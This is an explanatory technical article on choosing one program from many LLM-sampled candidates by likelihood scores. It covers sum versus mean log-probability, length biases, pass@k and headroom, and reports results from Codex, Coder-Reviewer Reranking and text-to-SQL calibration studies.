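# Reranking sampled programs by language-model likelihood

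## Choosing one program from many samples

Reranking chooses one program from several that a language model has written for the same task. The model writes, say, 25 programs from one plain-English description, a scoring rule ranks them, and the user gets the top one. Likelihood-based rules use a language model to compute the probability of the program given the description, the probability of the description given the program, or a combination of the two. The idea became popular after Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and found that picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token beat picking one at random.

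Let x be the task description and y a program. The description often comes with a little context, such as import lines or a function header. The model produces n programs from x, called candidates, which together form the pool. A selector picks one candidate, and hidden tests are then run to determine whether it is correct. The selector never has access to the hidden tests, but it may have a few visible tests, such as an input-output example in the description.

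*Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2022) illustrates the setting with a function that should "return the decimal part of the input number". The paper's candidate program returns the fractional part from Python's `math.modf`. Another plausible candidate would return `num % 1`. Both give 0.25 for 1.25, but for −1.25 the first gives −0.25 and the second gives 0.75, and it is unclear from the description which the user wanted. If the hidden tests contain only positive numbers, both programs count as correct.

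### Why rank without running the candidates

Where good tests exist, running every candidate on them is a hard method to beat, but often there are none. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, where a programmer types a function's header and a comment and waits for the rest. Nobody has written tests for the function yet, and a hundred completions would overwhelm the programmer, so the tool has to choose one.

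Writing the missing tests automatically is easy for some kinds of code and awkward for others. Zhang and colleagues note that a useful test of plotting code would need complicated assertions about a figure object, and that each additional test of a database query needs a different database.

Running untrusted code is also a risk. Chen and colleagues evaluated Codex in a sandbox that isolated the generated programs from the host machine and firewalled them from the network, because a program might alter files or leak data. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, add that even when tests exist, they may be unreliable. Execution also takes more computation as the pool and the test suite grow. For this reason, even Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), who firmly favour execution in *DOCE*, look for ways to use fewer tests. Scoring by likelihood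 takes little computation by comparison. Cao and colleagues measured 0.22 seconds per task to score ten candidates with a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, not counting the time to generate them.

### How a model assigns a probability to a program

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given everything so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole program is the product of these, one factor per token:

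p(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) · …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a program gets longer. A program of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.0000000007, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. In natural logarithms, each of these tokens contributes about −0.105, and the program's log-probability is about −21. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable program. The total over all tokens is called the sum log-probability, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability.

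Token counts depend on the model's vocabulary as well as on the program. Chen and colleagues gave Codex extra tokens for runs of whitespace, and the same code then took about 30% fewer tokens. Log-probabilities are therefore hard to compare between models that split text differently. This problem does not arise when a single model scores all the samples.

One common way to get a program out of these probabilities is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It yields one program, not necessarily the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a program of probability at most 0.30, while the best program that starts with B has probability 0.36.

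Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different programs. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much they vary. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With the tokens A and B above, the temperature of 0.4 used by Zhang and colleagues changes the odds from 60–40 to about 73–27, and the 1.2 used by Cao and colleagues changes them to about 58–42. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability (usually 95%).

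The sampling temperature affects which programs are sampled, but the ranking uses the unscaled probability p(y | x). A program that is unlikely under the model therefore gets a low score, even if a high temperature made it more likely to be sampled.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function header, a description and an average of 7.7 tests. MBPP has 974 Python questions, 500 of them for testing. Its sanitized subset has 427 questions in the version Zhang and colleagues used. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of these benchmarks with test suites more than 35 times larger, according to Li and colleagues. BigCodeBench is harder, with more complex instructions and a wider range of function calls.

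Three other sets go beyond short Python functions. Spider requires SQL queries, with 1,034 in its test portion. A query is correct if it returns the same values from the database as the reference query. The matplotlib subset of DS-1000, a data-science benchmark, has 155 plotting questions adapted from Stack Overflow. NL2Bash requires Unix shell commands. It has no execution test because a safe environment for running arbitrary shell commands is difficult to set up. The score is instead character-level BLEU-4, which measures how much text the candidate shares with a reference command.

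A better NL2Bash score means the chosen command is more similar to the reference, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a passed test. When Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores for correct and incorrect Codex programs on four HumanEval problems, the two distributions overlapped heavily.

### Pass@k

The usual measure of a code model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. One could estimate it by drawing k programs per task and counting successes, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their case), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each task

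pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections that contain only wrong programs. They then average over tasks.

Suppose two of five samples are correct and k is 2. Of the C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, C(3, 2) = 3 contain no correct program, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of correct samples, which is 0.4 here. Using that share as the probability that each sample is correct gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for pass@2, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased and too low on average.

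Pass@k rises steeply with k. On HumanEval, the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, reached 28.8% at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. These 2021 scores are long out of date, but the gap between the first and the last made selection look worthwhile. The model could produce a correct program for most of the problems within a hundred tries, but that program still had to be picked out from the rest.

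The best temperature also depends on k. For a smaller Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the average program worse but the samples more varied, and variety helps pass@100 because only one of the hundred samples has to succeed.

### Random selection, the oracle and headroom

A selector needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is random selection, a uniform pick from the pool. Its expected accuracy can be calculated without drawing any picks, as the share of correct candidates in each pool, averaged over tasks. The ceiling is the oracle, which picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. Its accuracy is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, which is pass@k with k equal to the pool size. Cao and colleagues call the difference between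 the two accuracies the headroom, which is the most that any ranking of that pool can gain over a random pick.

If three tasks have ten candidates each, with ten correct for the first task, four for the second and none for the third, random selection scores an average of (1 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or 46.7%. The oracle scores 2/3, or 66.7%. The 20-point gap between them comes entirely from the second task, because the choice of candidate doesn't affect the result on the other two.

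*Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, Facebook Research's code release for the paper by Zhang and colleagues, includes the printed results of one run on sanitized MBPP with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a Codex model from 2022. The run used a sampling temperature of 0.4 and 25 candidates per task. Random selection gets 55.6% and the oracle 78.9%, so reranking can gain at most 23.3 points over random selection. The choice of score made no difference for about 21% of the tasks, because their pools held no correct program.

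Dividing a method's gain by the headroom puts it on a common scale:

share of headroom = (method − random) / (oracle − random)

In the same run, ranking by mean log-probability gets 58.3%, a gain of 2.7 points, or about 12% of the headroom. This share is 0% for a method no better than chance, 100% for the oracle, and negative for a method worse than chance. The printout shows 0.01 next to every result, apparently the spread over the 50 random redraws of the pool behind each average, so a difference of a few tenths of a point in this table is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

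Similar raw gains can be very different shares of the headroom. Cao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight code model from 2024, with pools of ten programs. Ranking by sum log-probability gained 3.3 points over random selection on MBPP+ and 3.2 on BigCodeBench. The headroom was 21.0 points on MBPP+ but only 8.9 on BigCodeBench, so ranking recovered about 16% of it on MBPP+ and 36% on BigCodeBench.

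Headroom can be small even when a model is far from perfect. In the same experiments, Llama-3-70B's pools on BigCodeBench had 8.7 points of headroom. Random selection scored 36.9%, so the oracle scored 45.6%, which means more than half of the pools contained no correct program. Most tasks there resembled the first or third in the toy example, where a better ranking method would not have helped.

Researchers often clean the pool of samples before computing the random baseline. Zhang and colleagues remove degenerate programs, meaning near-empty or highly repetitive ones that can score well without doing the task. Cao and colleagues discard candidates that are not valid Python and sample replacements. Both steps tend to make a random pick a little better than a raw sample from the model. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect only for code-davinci-002, with programs that crash already removed,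 and found it modest. Rejecting degenerate programs raised random selection by 1.2 points on HumanEval and 0.7 on sanitized MBPP.

A gain over random selection is a fair measure of how well a score ranks a given pool, but whether the pool was worth generating depends on the comparison with greedy decoding. A user who wants only one program would normally use greedy decoding, which generates one program instead of dozens, rather than sample at a high temperature and pick at random. Li and colleagues report both baselines for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, with pools of 50 candidates sampled at a temperature of 1.6. On HumanEval+, random selection got 30.2%, greedy decoding 39.0% and the oracle 76.2%, so a ranking method would have to close 19% of the gap between random selection and the oracle to match greedy decoding. Greedy decoding's lead was smaller on their version of sanitized MBPP with the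 larger test suites, at 44.8% against 41.9%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive-programming problems that they sampled at 1.2, the two were nearly equal, at 13.4% and 13.3%.

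## Scoring a program by its own probability: sum or mean

The most direct score for a candidate program is its forward likelihood, the sum or mean of its token log-probabilities given the description. The choice between sum and mean can matter more than the choice to rerank. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues got 44.0% from random selection, 56.5% from ranking by the mean and 38.7% from ranking by the sum.

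### The two formulas

For a candidate y made of L tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_L, the scores are

sum(y) = log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_L | x, t₁, …, t_(L−1))

mean(y) = sum(y) / L

and the selector returns the candidate with the highest value. Zhang and colleagues call the first score "Coder" and the second "N. Coder", for normalized. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, call them maximum likelihood and maximum average log likelihood.

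Raising e to the sum of a program's token log-probabilities gives the probability of the whole program. Raising e to their mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is roughly how predictable a typical token was. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to minus the mean, so the candidate with the highest mean has the lowest perplexity.

The sum and the mean rank candidates with the same number of tokens in the same order, so they can disagree only when candidates differ in length.

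### Computing the scores

The procedure takes one pass of the model per candidate:

1. Build the prompt x exactly as it was for sampling, including any worked examples and context.
2. Append the candidate and run the model over the combined text. A single pass gives the probability of every token, because the text is already there and the model has nothing to generate.
3. Read off the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens and ignore those of the prompt.
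4. Add them up, and for the mean divide by their number.
5. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Most models can also return these probabilities while they generate, as Shi and colleagues point out, and then the extra pass is unnecessary.

Cao and colleagues state the rule in the third step explicitly and sum over the candidate's code tokens only. Including the prompt tokens by mistake would not affect a ranking by sum, since the prompt adds the same amount to every candidate, but it can change the winner when candidates are ranked by mean. Suppose one candidate has 10 tokens and a log-probability sum of −4, and another has 30 tokens and a sum of −15. Their means are −0.40 and −0.50, so the shorter one wins. If a 50-token prompt with a sum of −100 is included, the means become −1.73 and −1.44, and the longer one wins only because the prompt's sum is averaged over more tokens.

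**The stop token.** The model also assigns a probability to the program ending where it does. Without the stop token, the score is the probability that the output begins with y, which is never smaller than the probability that the output is exactly y. This matters most for short candidates. If one candidate consists of the first two lines of another, it always has the higher sum when the stop token is left out, however improbable an ending after two lines was. Including the stop token lowers the short candidate's sum according to how improbable that ending was.

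Whether to count the ending in a program's score depends on how generation stops. Shi and colleagues expect the model to close each program with a tag, as the examples in their prompt do, and otherwise cut it off at 1,024 tokens. Chen and colleagues stop Codex when it starts a new line with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. With several stop strings, the probability of stopping is the total over all of them, so the probability of the one that was generated understates it. A single end token is easy to count for every candidate. If there isn't one, it is safer to leave the ending out for all candidates than to count it for some. A candidate that reached the length limit has no ending, so its score is for an unfinished program.

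Comments don't change what a program does, but they change both scores. Every comment token lowers the sum, while a predictable comment, such as a restatement of the task, can raise the mean. Zhang and colleagues strip comments and docstrings from Python candidates and blank out printed messages, mainly so that candidates don't score higher just for sharing words with the description. One can score a stripped program by running the model again on the cleaned text, or by keeping the original token probabilities and skipping the comment tokens. The second method takes less compute, but the probabilities of the code after a comment still depend on that comment.

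The same reasoning applies to other tokens that don't affect the result. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) built a score for SQL queries that skips extra whitespace, redundant parentheses and optional keywords, and adds together the probabilities of spellings that differ only in capitalization. They judged it by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct query scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. On BIRD, a benchmark of fairly complex queries, AUC fell by 5.7% when they put the uninformative tokens back and by 3.8% when they stopped merging upper and lower case. They compared scores across different questions, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same cleaning helps choose between candidates for one question.

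Identical candidates get identical scores, so removing duplicates doesn't change which program comes first. Li and colleagues break ties by taking the earliest candidate in the pool. Removing duplicates does change the random baseline, so a fair baseline keeps them. For example, if a pool has six copies of one correct program and four different wrong ones, a random pick is correct 60% of the time. Removing the duplicates leaves five programs, only one of them correct, which lowers the figure to 20%. A selector that picks the correct program then appears to gain 80 percentage points instead of 40.

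**Temperature.** The ranking uses unscaled probabilities, with no nucleus cut-off. Rescaling by temperature could change the ranking because a token's rescaled probability depends on how the remaining probability is divided among its alternatives. At a temperature of 0.4, a token with a raw probability of 0.6 rises to 0.73 if there is one alternative with probability 0.4, but to 0.999 if there are forty alternatives with probability 0.01 each. Two programs with equal raw scores can therefore get very different rescaled scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token at each step approaches 1. A program made up of such tokens then approaches a log-probability of zero, the highest possible score, whether the model was nearly certain of them or barely preferred them.

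Zhang and colleagues sample from a temperature-scaled model and write the ranking score as plain log p(y | x). The notation suggests that they use raw probabilities, though they don't say so. Anyone who takes log-probabilities from generation software should check whether they are raw or temperature-scaled.

### Two length biases

An example with invented numbers shows how both scores can fail on the same pool. Candidate A is a bare `return` statement, candidate B is the correct program, and candidate C prints nearly the same line over and over.

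| Candidate | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Geometric mean of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bare return | 3 | −4.5 | −1.50 | 0.22 |
| B, correct program | 20 | −8.0 | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| C, repetitive program | 150 | −22.0 | −0.15 | 0.86 |

A has the highest sum and C has the highest mean. The correct program comes second on both scores, so neither score selects it.

The sum favors short programs because each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. A's tokens are individually improbable, but there are only three, and the model assigns A as a whole about 33 times the probability of B. To match A's total, B's 20 tokens would need an average log-probability of −0.225, or a typical probability of 80% each, compared with 22% for A's tokens.

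Dividing by length removes this handicap but introduces another bias. Adding a token with log-probability ℓ to a program with L tokens and mean log-probability m changes the mean by (ℓ − m) / (L + 1). The mean therefore rises whenever the new token is more predictable than the program's average, even if the token does nothing useful. B has a mean of −0.40, so any extra token with a probability above 67% would improve its score.

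Repetitive code contains many such tokens, because after a few similar lines the next one is easy to predict. Suppose the log-probabilities of C's first 30 tokens add up to −16, and each of the remaining 120 tokens has a log-probability of −0.05, which is a probability of about 95%. After 30 tokens, C's mean is −0.53, worse than B's. After 12 more, it is above B's, and by the end it has reached −0.15. The early improbable tokens still lower the mean, but by less, because it is now taken over 150 tokens.

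Zhang and colleagues found both biases when they plotted the two scores against length for code-davinci-002's programs of up to 300 tokens. The sum favoured short programs, many of which contained only a `return` or `pass` statement, while the mean favoured long ones, many of which were repetitive. When the researchers added artificial examples of both kinds to the pools, the near-empty programs ranked high by the sum and the repetitive ones ranked high by the mean.

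A bigger pool can make the results worse, because a single degenerate program with a very high score can displace a good candidate. If 1% of samples are like that, a pool of 25 has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 100 has a 63% chance. Shi and colleagues observed this effect with an earlier Codex model on three benchmarks. Most selection methods improved with more samples, but selection by the mean got steadily worse. They attributed this to programs with needless repetition.

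Repetition is the extreme case of a more general problem, which is that some correct programs contain more boilerplate than others, and boilerplate is predictable. *From Words to Code* (2023), which covers programs that process a user's data, warns that candidate length can distort the average. It treats the claim that all candidates have about the same number of predictable tokens as an assumption.

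An adjustable length penalty allows a compromise between the sum and the mean. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on turning compiled machine code back into source code, includes as a baseline a log-probability score with a length penalty whose strength depends on a parameter α. The simplest penalty of this kind divides the sum by L^α, which gives the sum at α = 0 and the mean at α = 1. In the invented example, any α between about 0.31 and 0.50 ranks the correct program, B, first. At α = 0.4, A scores −2.90, B −2.41 and C −2.96.

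That range depends entirely on the three invented candidates, and a different pool would have a different range or none. Choosing α well requires tasks with known answers, which a user who reranks because there are no tests may not have. Cao and colleagues use the plain sum because they argue that length normalization can add its own biases.

### The Codex experiment of 2021

Chen and colleagues compared the sum and the mean on HumanEval, with samples from the 12-billion-parameter Codex model at a temperature of 0.8. Ranking by the mean beat random selection, but ranking by the sum could do slightly worse. Ranking by the probability of the description given the program also beat random selection, but by less than the mean did.

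The Codex paper's most widely quoted numbers come from Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions from programming contests and open-source projects. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample. With 100 samples, the candidate with the highest mean token log-probability was correct for 44.5% of the problems, and at least one candidate was correct for 77.5%. Averaged over pool sizes from 1 to 100, ranking by the mean gained 11.6 points over random selection, more than two points above the same average for plain Codex.

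The 37.7% probably isn't a random-selection score, which would explain why the step from 37.7% to 44.5% is only 6.8 points, well below the average gain of 11.6. The caption of the paper's opening chart gives a temperature of 0.8 for all samples, but according to the section on Codex-S, its single-sample results use a temperature of 0, which means greedy decoding. A later comparison with a model that writes descriptions gives Codex-S a single-sample rate of 32.2%, apparently at a temperature of 0.8.

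If 32.2% is the random baseline, picking the best of 100 samples by mean log-probability gains 12.3 points, close to the average gain of 11.6. Chen and colleagues don't state that this is the baseline, so it is an inference. If it is right, reranking 100 samples beats a single greedy program by only about 7 points and recovers roughly 27% of the gap between a random pick and the oracle. That share is approximate because the oracle figure may come from samples at a higher temperature than the others.

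### Eight models and six benchmarks

Results from one model on one benchmark aren't enough to tell whether the mean is generally the better score. The 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues covers eight models: three Codex models from OpenAI (code-davinci-002, code-davinci-001 and the smaller code-cushman), two InCoder models with 6 and 1 billion parameters, and three CodeGen models with 16, 6 and 2 billion. InCoder and CodeGen are open-weight families, also from 2022.

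On HumanEval, sanitized MBPP and the plotting part of DS-1000, the prompt contained only the task. On the full MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash, it also contained three solved examples. For each task, Zhang and colleagues sampled 125 programs at a temperature of 0.4, with a limit of 300 tokens. They then drew 25 of these at random, used each score to pick one, and repeated this 50 times to average out random variation. They used these settings throughout without tuning them, because most of the benchmarks have no separate validation set.

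Before ranking, they removed degenerate programs. These were Python functions with only a `return` or `pass`, and any candidate that a standard compression program could shrink to less than a quarter of its size, a sign of heavy repetition.

The paper's main results also use an executability filter, which requires running the code. The next table leaves it out. Each cell gives the results for random selection, ranking by the sum and ranking by the mean, in that order. The figures are percentages of correct picks, except on NL2Bash, where they are BLEU scores.

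| Model | HumanEval | MBPP sanitized | Plotting | MBPP | Spider | NL2Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 44.0 / 38.7 / 56.5 | 55.6 / 55.9 / 58.3 | 53.7 / 55.4 / 57.1 | 53.6 / 55.4 / 55.5 | 62.8 / 71.5 / 67.4 | 60.0 / 57.4 / 61.0 |
| code-davinci-001 | 34.6 / 29.0 / 44.2 | 50.0 / 52.3 / 53.6 | 34.7 / 47.8 / 44.8 | 46.9 / 49.8 / 50.6 | 46.0 / 56.8 / 56.5 | 55.2 / 48.0 / 49.9 |
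| code-cushman | 32.5 / 30.4 / 39.7 | 44.0 / 44.7 / 48.7 | 38.8 / 43.2 / 39.4 | 35.1 / 38.8 / 35.1 | 40.2 / 51.8 / 44.0 | 55.2 / 50.8 / 48.2 |
| InCoder-6B | 14.1 / 18.5 / 17.6 | 22.6 / 26.0 / 24.8 | 19.9 / 14.4 / 20.8 | 14.8 / 19.7 / 15.9 | 19.0 / 32.4 / 29.5 | 49.7 / 48.7 / 40.8 |
| InCoder-1B | 8.2 / 10.5 / 9.2 | 16.7 / 20.8 / 21.0 | 11.6 / 8.8 / 9.6 | 9.1 / 12.3 / 9.3 | 11.7 / 21.4 / 17.2 | 41.0 / 42.6 / 37.5 |
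| CodeGen-16B | 30.2 / 31.6 / 36.1 | 43.5 / 49.2 / 47.5 | 28.1 / 31.0 / 28.9 | 33.5 / 36.1 / 36.9 | 13.6 / 27.6 / 22.4 | 35.6 / 31.3 / 36.8 |
| CodeGen-6B | 25.1 / 27.5 / 29.8 | 40.1 / 45.1 / 44.0 | 20.4 / 21.9 / 21.8 | 28.5 / 32.7 / 32.4 | 21.1 / 30.4 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 25.2 / 32.9 |
| CodeGen-2B | 22.6 / 25.1 / 26.0 | 34.1 / 36.9 / 38.2 | 20.8 / 23.2 / 23.6 | 24.1 / 28.9 / 27.9 | 11.9 / 21.5 / 17.0 | 25.4 / 25.6 / 25.4 |

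On HumanEval, the mean does better than random selection for all eight models, by 1.0 to 12.5 points. The sum does worse than random selection for the three Codex models, by 2.1 to 5.6 points, and better for the other five. The drops for code-davinci-002 and code-davinci-001 are larger than the slight one Chen and colleagues described for Codex in 2021.

On Spider the order is reversed, and the sum beats the mean for all eight models, though by only 0.3 points for code-davinci-001. Both scores beat random selection for every model, the sum by 8.7 to 14.0 points. With the sum, CodeGen-16B's accuracy rises from random selection's 13.6% to 27.6%.

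Averaging over the eight models makes the contrast easier to see:

| Benchmark | Average gain of the sum over random | Average gain of the mean over random | Models for which the mean beats the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.0 | +6.0 | 6 of 8 |
| MBPP sanitized | +3.0 | +3.7 | 5 of 8 |
| Plotting | +2.2 | +2.3 | 4 of 8 |
| MBPP | +3.5 | +2.3 | 3 of 8 |
| Spider | +10.9 | +6.8 | 0 of 8 |
| NL2Bash (BLEU) | −3.2 | −2.9 | 4 of 8 |

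The sum does better in 26 of the 48 combinations and the mean in 22, so the study doesn't support a general rule that one score is better. The mean is a little more reliable at beating random selection. On the five benchmarks that check correctness, it does so in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 35 for the sum. The mean's only loss to random selection on those benchmarks is 2.0 points, for InCoder-1B on the plotting questions.

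On NL2Bash, reranking by the sum lowers the BLEU score for six of the eight models, and reranking by the mean lowers it for five, with some drops of eight points or more. Some of the selected commands may have been correct but worded differently from the reference, and BLEU also penalizes outputs shorter than the reference, which may count against the sum. Still, these results provide no evidence that forward likelihood helps with shell commands.

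Removing degenerate programs from the pools helps the sum more than the mean. In Zhang and colleagues' test with code-davinci-002, when these programs were kept, ranking by the sum lost 7.1 points on HumanEval and 4.5 on sanitized MBPP, while ranking by the mean lost 0.5 on each. Random selection lost only about a point. Ranking raw samples by the sum should therefore give worse results than the table shows, at least for Python functions.

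Even after the cleaning, ranking by the sum did worse than random selection for the Codex models on HumanEval. The rules for Python functions catch a function that does nothing, but not one that handles the easy case in two lines and ignores the rest. Programs like that may explain both the remaining loss and why the weaker models didn't show it, since most of their longer programs were wrong anyway and preferring short ones did little harm. Zhang and colleagues don't test either explanation.

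Results on newer models are similarly uneven. Li and colleagues ranked their pools of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct samples by the mean. On HumanEval+, this scored 8.5 points above random selection and just below greedy decoding. On sanitized MBPP, it scored only 0.7 points above random selection and again fell below greedy decoding. On LiveCodeBench, it reached 16.3%, about three points above both baselines. The sum has also done better on recent open-weight models than the Codex results suggest, beating random selection in 10 of the 12 settings that Cao and colleagues tested.

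### Why SQL may reverse the order

Zhang and colleagues don't analyse why the sum does so well on Spider, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The most natural explanation is that the sum has few trivial candidates to favour, so its main weakness matters less. A SQL query for a simple question is short, but it can't shrink to almost nothing as a Python function can, because it has to name at least a table and what to take from it.

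The mean can favour a query with superfluous clauses. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the correct query has 12 tokens and a sum of −3.0. Another candidate adds a filter that the question didn't ask for, which takes six more tokens with a combined log-probability of −1.0. The correct query has the better sum, −3.0 against −4.0, but the longer one has the better mean, −0.22 against −0.25, because the tokens of the extra filter are more predictable than the rest. If superfluous clauses are a common mistake in SQL, the mean will often favour them. The sum can instead favour a query that leaves out a necessary filter. The sum's lead on Spider suggests that this happened less often, but nobody has counted the two kinds of error in these pools.

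Work on how far to trust a single query offers some indirect support. Entezari Maleki and colleagues compared the product of the token probabilities, which ranks queries exactly as the sum of log-probabilities does, with their arithmetic average, which is similar but not identical to the mean log-probability. On Spider, the product had the higher AUC for all four models they tested, for example 77.2 against 68.4 with GPT-4o-mini. On BIRD, the average had the higher AUC for all four, with 75.2 against 72.4 for the same model. They attribute this difference largely to length. About half of the Spider queries in their analysis had at most 15 tokens, while more than 80% of the BIRD queries had more than 25.

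Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, found no such switch. They compared the product with the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the mean log-probability. With Llama 8B as the scoring model, the product won on both benchmarks, by 78.5 to 62.0 on Spider and 74.6 to 69.7 on BIRD. It also beat the arithmetic average on BIRD, so the different kind of average can't explain why the two papers disagree. Both papers did find that the product's advantage is much smaller on BIRD, as the length explanation predicts.

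However, both papers compare queries across different questions, which gives the product an advantage it wouldn't have in reranking. Harder questions tend to need longer queries, and models get them wrong more often, so a score that falls with length separates correct from incorrect queries partly by picking out the hard questions. In reranking, all the candidates in a pool answer the same question, so the score can't benefit from differences in difficulty.

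Spider and HumanEval differ in more than query length. The Spider prompts contained three solved examples, while the HumanEval prompts contained none. Examples show the model what a finished answer looks like, which may reduce the number of odd short programs. Results on the two MBPP benchmarks are weak evidence of this effect. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems from the same collection, but the mean has the larger average gain without examples and the sum has the larger one with them. The prompts and sets of problems also differ in other ways, which could explain the result.

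The sum did badly on NL2Bash, even though shell commands are also short and those prompts also contained examples. Short outputs alone are evidently not enough for the sum to do well, unless the BLEU scoring explains the result. A cleaner test would take one set of SQL pools, sort the questions by how much their candidates vary in length, and check whether the sum's lead comes from pools where some candidates have superfluous clauses.

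## Why probable programs are more often correct, and when the most probable one is wrong

Forward likelihood uses no tests, so it can beat random selection only if more predictable programs are more likely to work. The usual explanation is that code models are trained on mostly working code, which correct programs resemble, while a mistake often puts an unusual token in a familiar place.

Suppose a correct program has a token with probability 0.80 where a buggy one has a token with probability 0.05, and the two are otherwise equally predictable. The bug lowers the sum log-probability by log(0.80 / 0.05), or about 2.8, however long the program is. In a 100-token program, it lowers the mean by only 0.028. Both scores rank the correct program first, but small differences elsewhere could easily reverse the order, especially for the mean.

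### Bugs in human-written code

The idea that bugs look improbable predates large language models. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 bug-fixing changes from ten open-source Java projects. They treated the lines that a fix removed as buggy and compared them with lines that no fix had touched. Their language model predicted each token from the few tokens around it, using patterns from the same file and the project's other files. They scored each line by its entropy, the negative mean base-2 log-probability of its tokens, so a higher score means a more surprising line.

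Where a fix removed at most two lines, the buggy lines had 1.67 to 1.80 bits more entropy per token than other lines, so their typical token was about 3.2 to 3.5 times less probable. When fixes of up to 30 lines were included, the difference shrank to between 0.80 and 0.84 bits, perhaps because large fixes also replace many harmless lines. Entropy also fell when programmers replaced the buggy lines, by 1.52 to 1.62 bits for the smallest fixes.

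In one example from the networking library Netty, a programmer called `setSuccess` although the same file used `trySuccess` three times. The buggy line had an entropy of 5.96 bits and the corrected line 1.34, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 1.6% and 40%.

These are differences between averages, and the two groups of lines overlap heavily. If the entropies were normally distributed, a random buggy line would have higher entropy than a random other line about 65% of the time for the smallest fixes, and 57% of the time for the full set. Ray and colleagues also describe a counterexample in which someone copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The fix raised the line's entropy by 5.75 bits because it replaced a familiar line with a new one.

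Likelihood is harder to use for reranking than for finding bugs in a repository, because the candidates come from the same model that scores them. Sampling rarely produces very improbable mistakes, so many of the errors among the candidates have fairly high probability under the model.

### Confidence and test results

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) compared token probabilities with test results for GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B, using one greedy output per task. On line completion in real Python projects, only 52% of the completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. The models' overall pass rates were between 29% and 33%, so high-probability completions were still more likely to work.

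They then rescaled the probabilities by fitting a logistic curve on part of the data and testing it on the rest. They measured the predictions with a skill score, which is 0 for always predicting the average pass rate and 1 for perfect predictions. The next table gives the results for whole functions. As in the previous section's SQL studies, the product ranks programs in the same order as the sum, and the average is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities.

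| Model | HumanEval, product | HumanEval, average | MBPP, product | MBPP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Codex | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| CodeGen2-16B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At least one of the two measures provides some information about correctness for GPT-3.5 and Codex, but neither provides more than almost no information for CodeGen2. Program length in characters had a skill score between −0.03 and 0.01 on the same tasks, so the product's skill with the two OpenAI models is unlikely to come only from its tendency to rank short programs higher.

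Like those SQL studies, this one compares programs across tasks, so part of the signal may come from task difficulty. Poor calibration matters less for reranking than these results might suggest, because fitting an increasing curve to a score makes its values more accurate as probabilities but keeps the candidates in the same order. The program chosen from each pool therefore stays the same.

### Sharpening

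Research on "sharpening" tries to improve a model's answers using the model's own probabilities. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward the responses it scores as more certain. If the score is the log-probability of the whole response, picking the most probable of several samples is a simple form of sharpening, and is the same as ranking them by the sum of their token log-probabilities.

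One explanation for the possible gain is that scoring a response is computationally easier than finding the most probable one. Scoring takes one pass of the model, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case. A model may therefore give a good answer a high probability relative to other answers and still rarely produce it. Sampling many answers and scoring them is a way to search for it.

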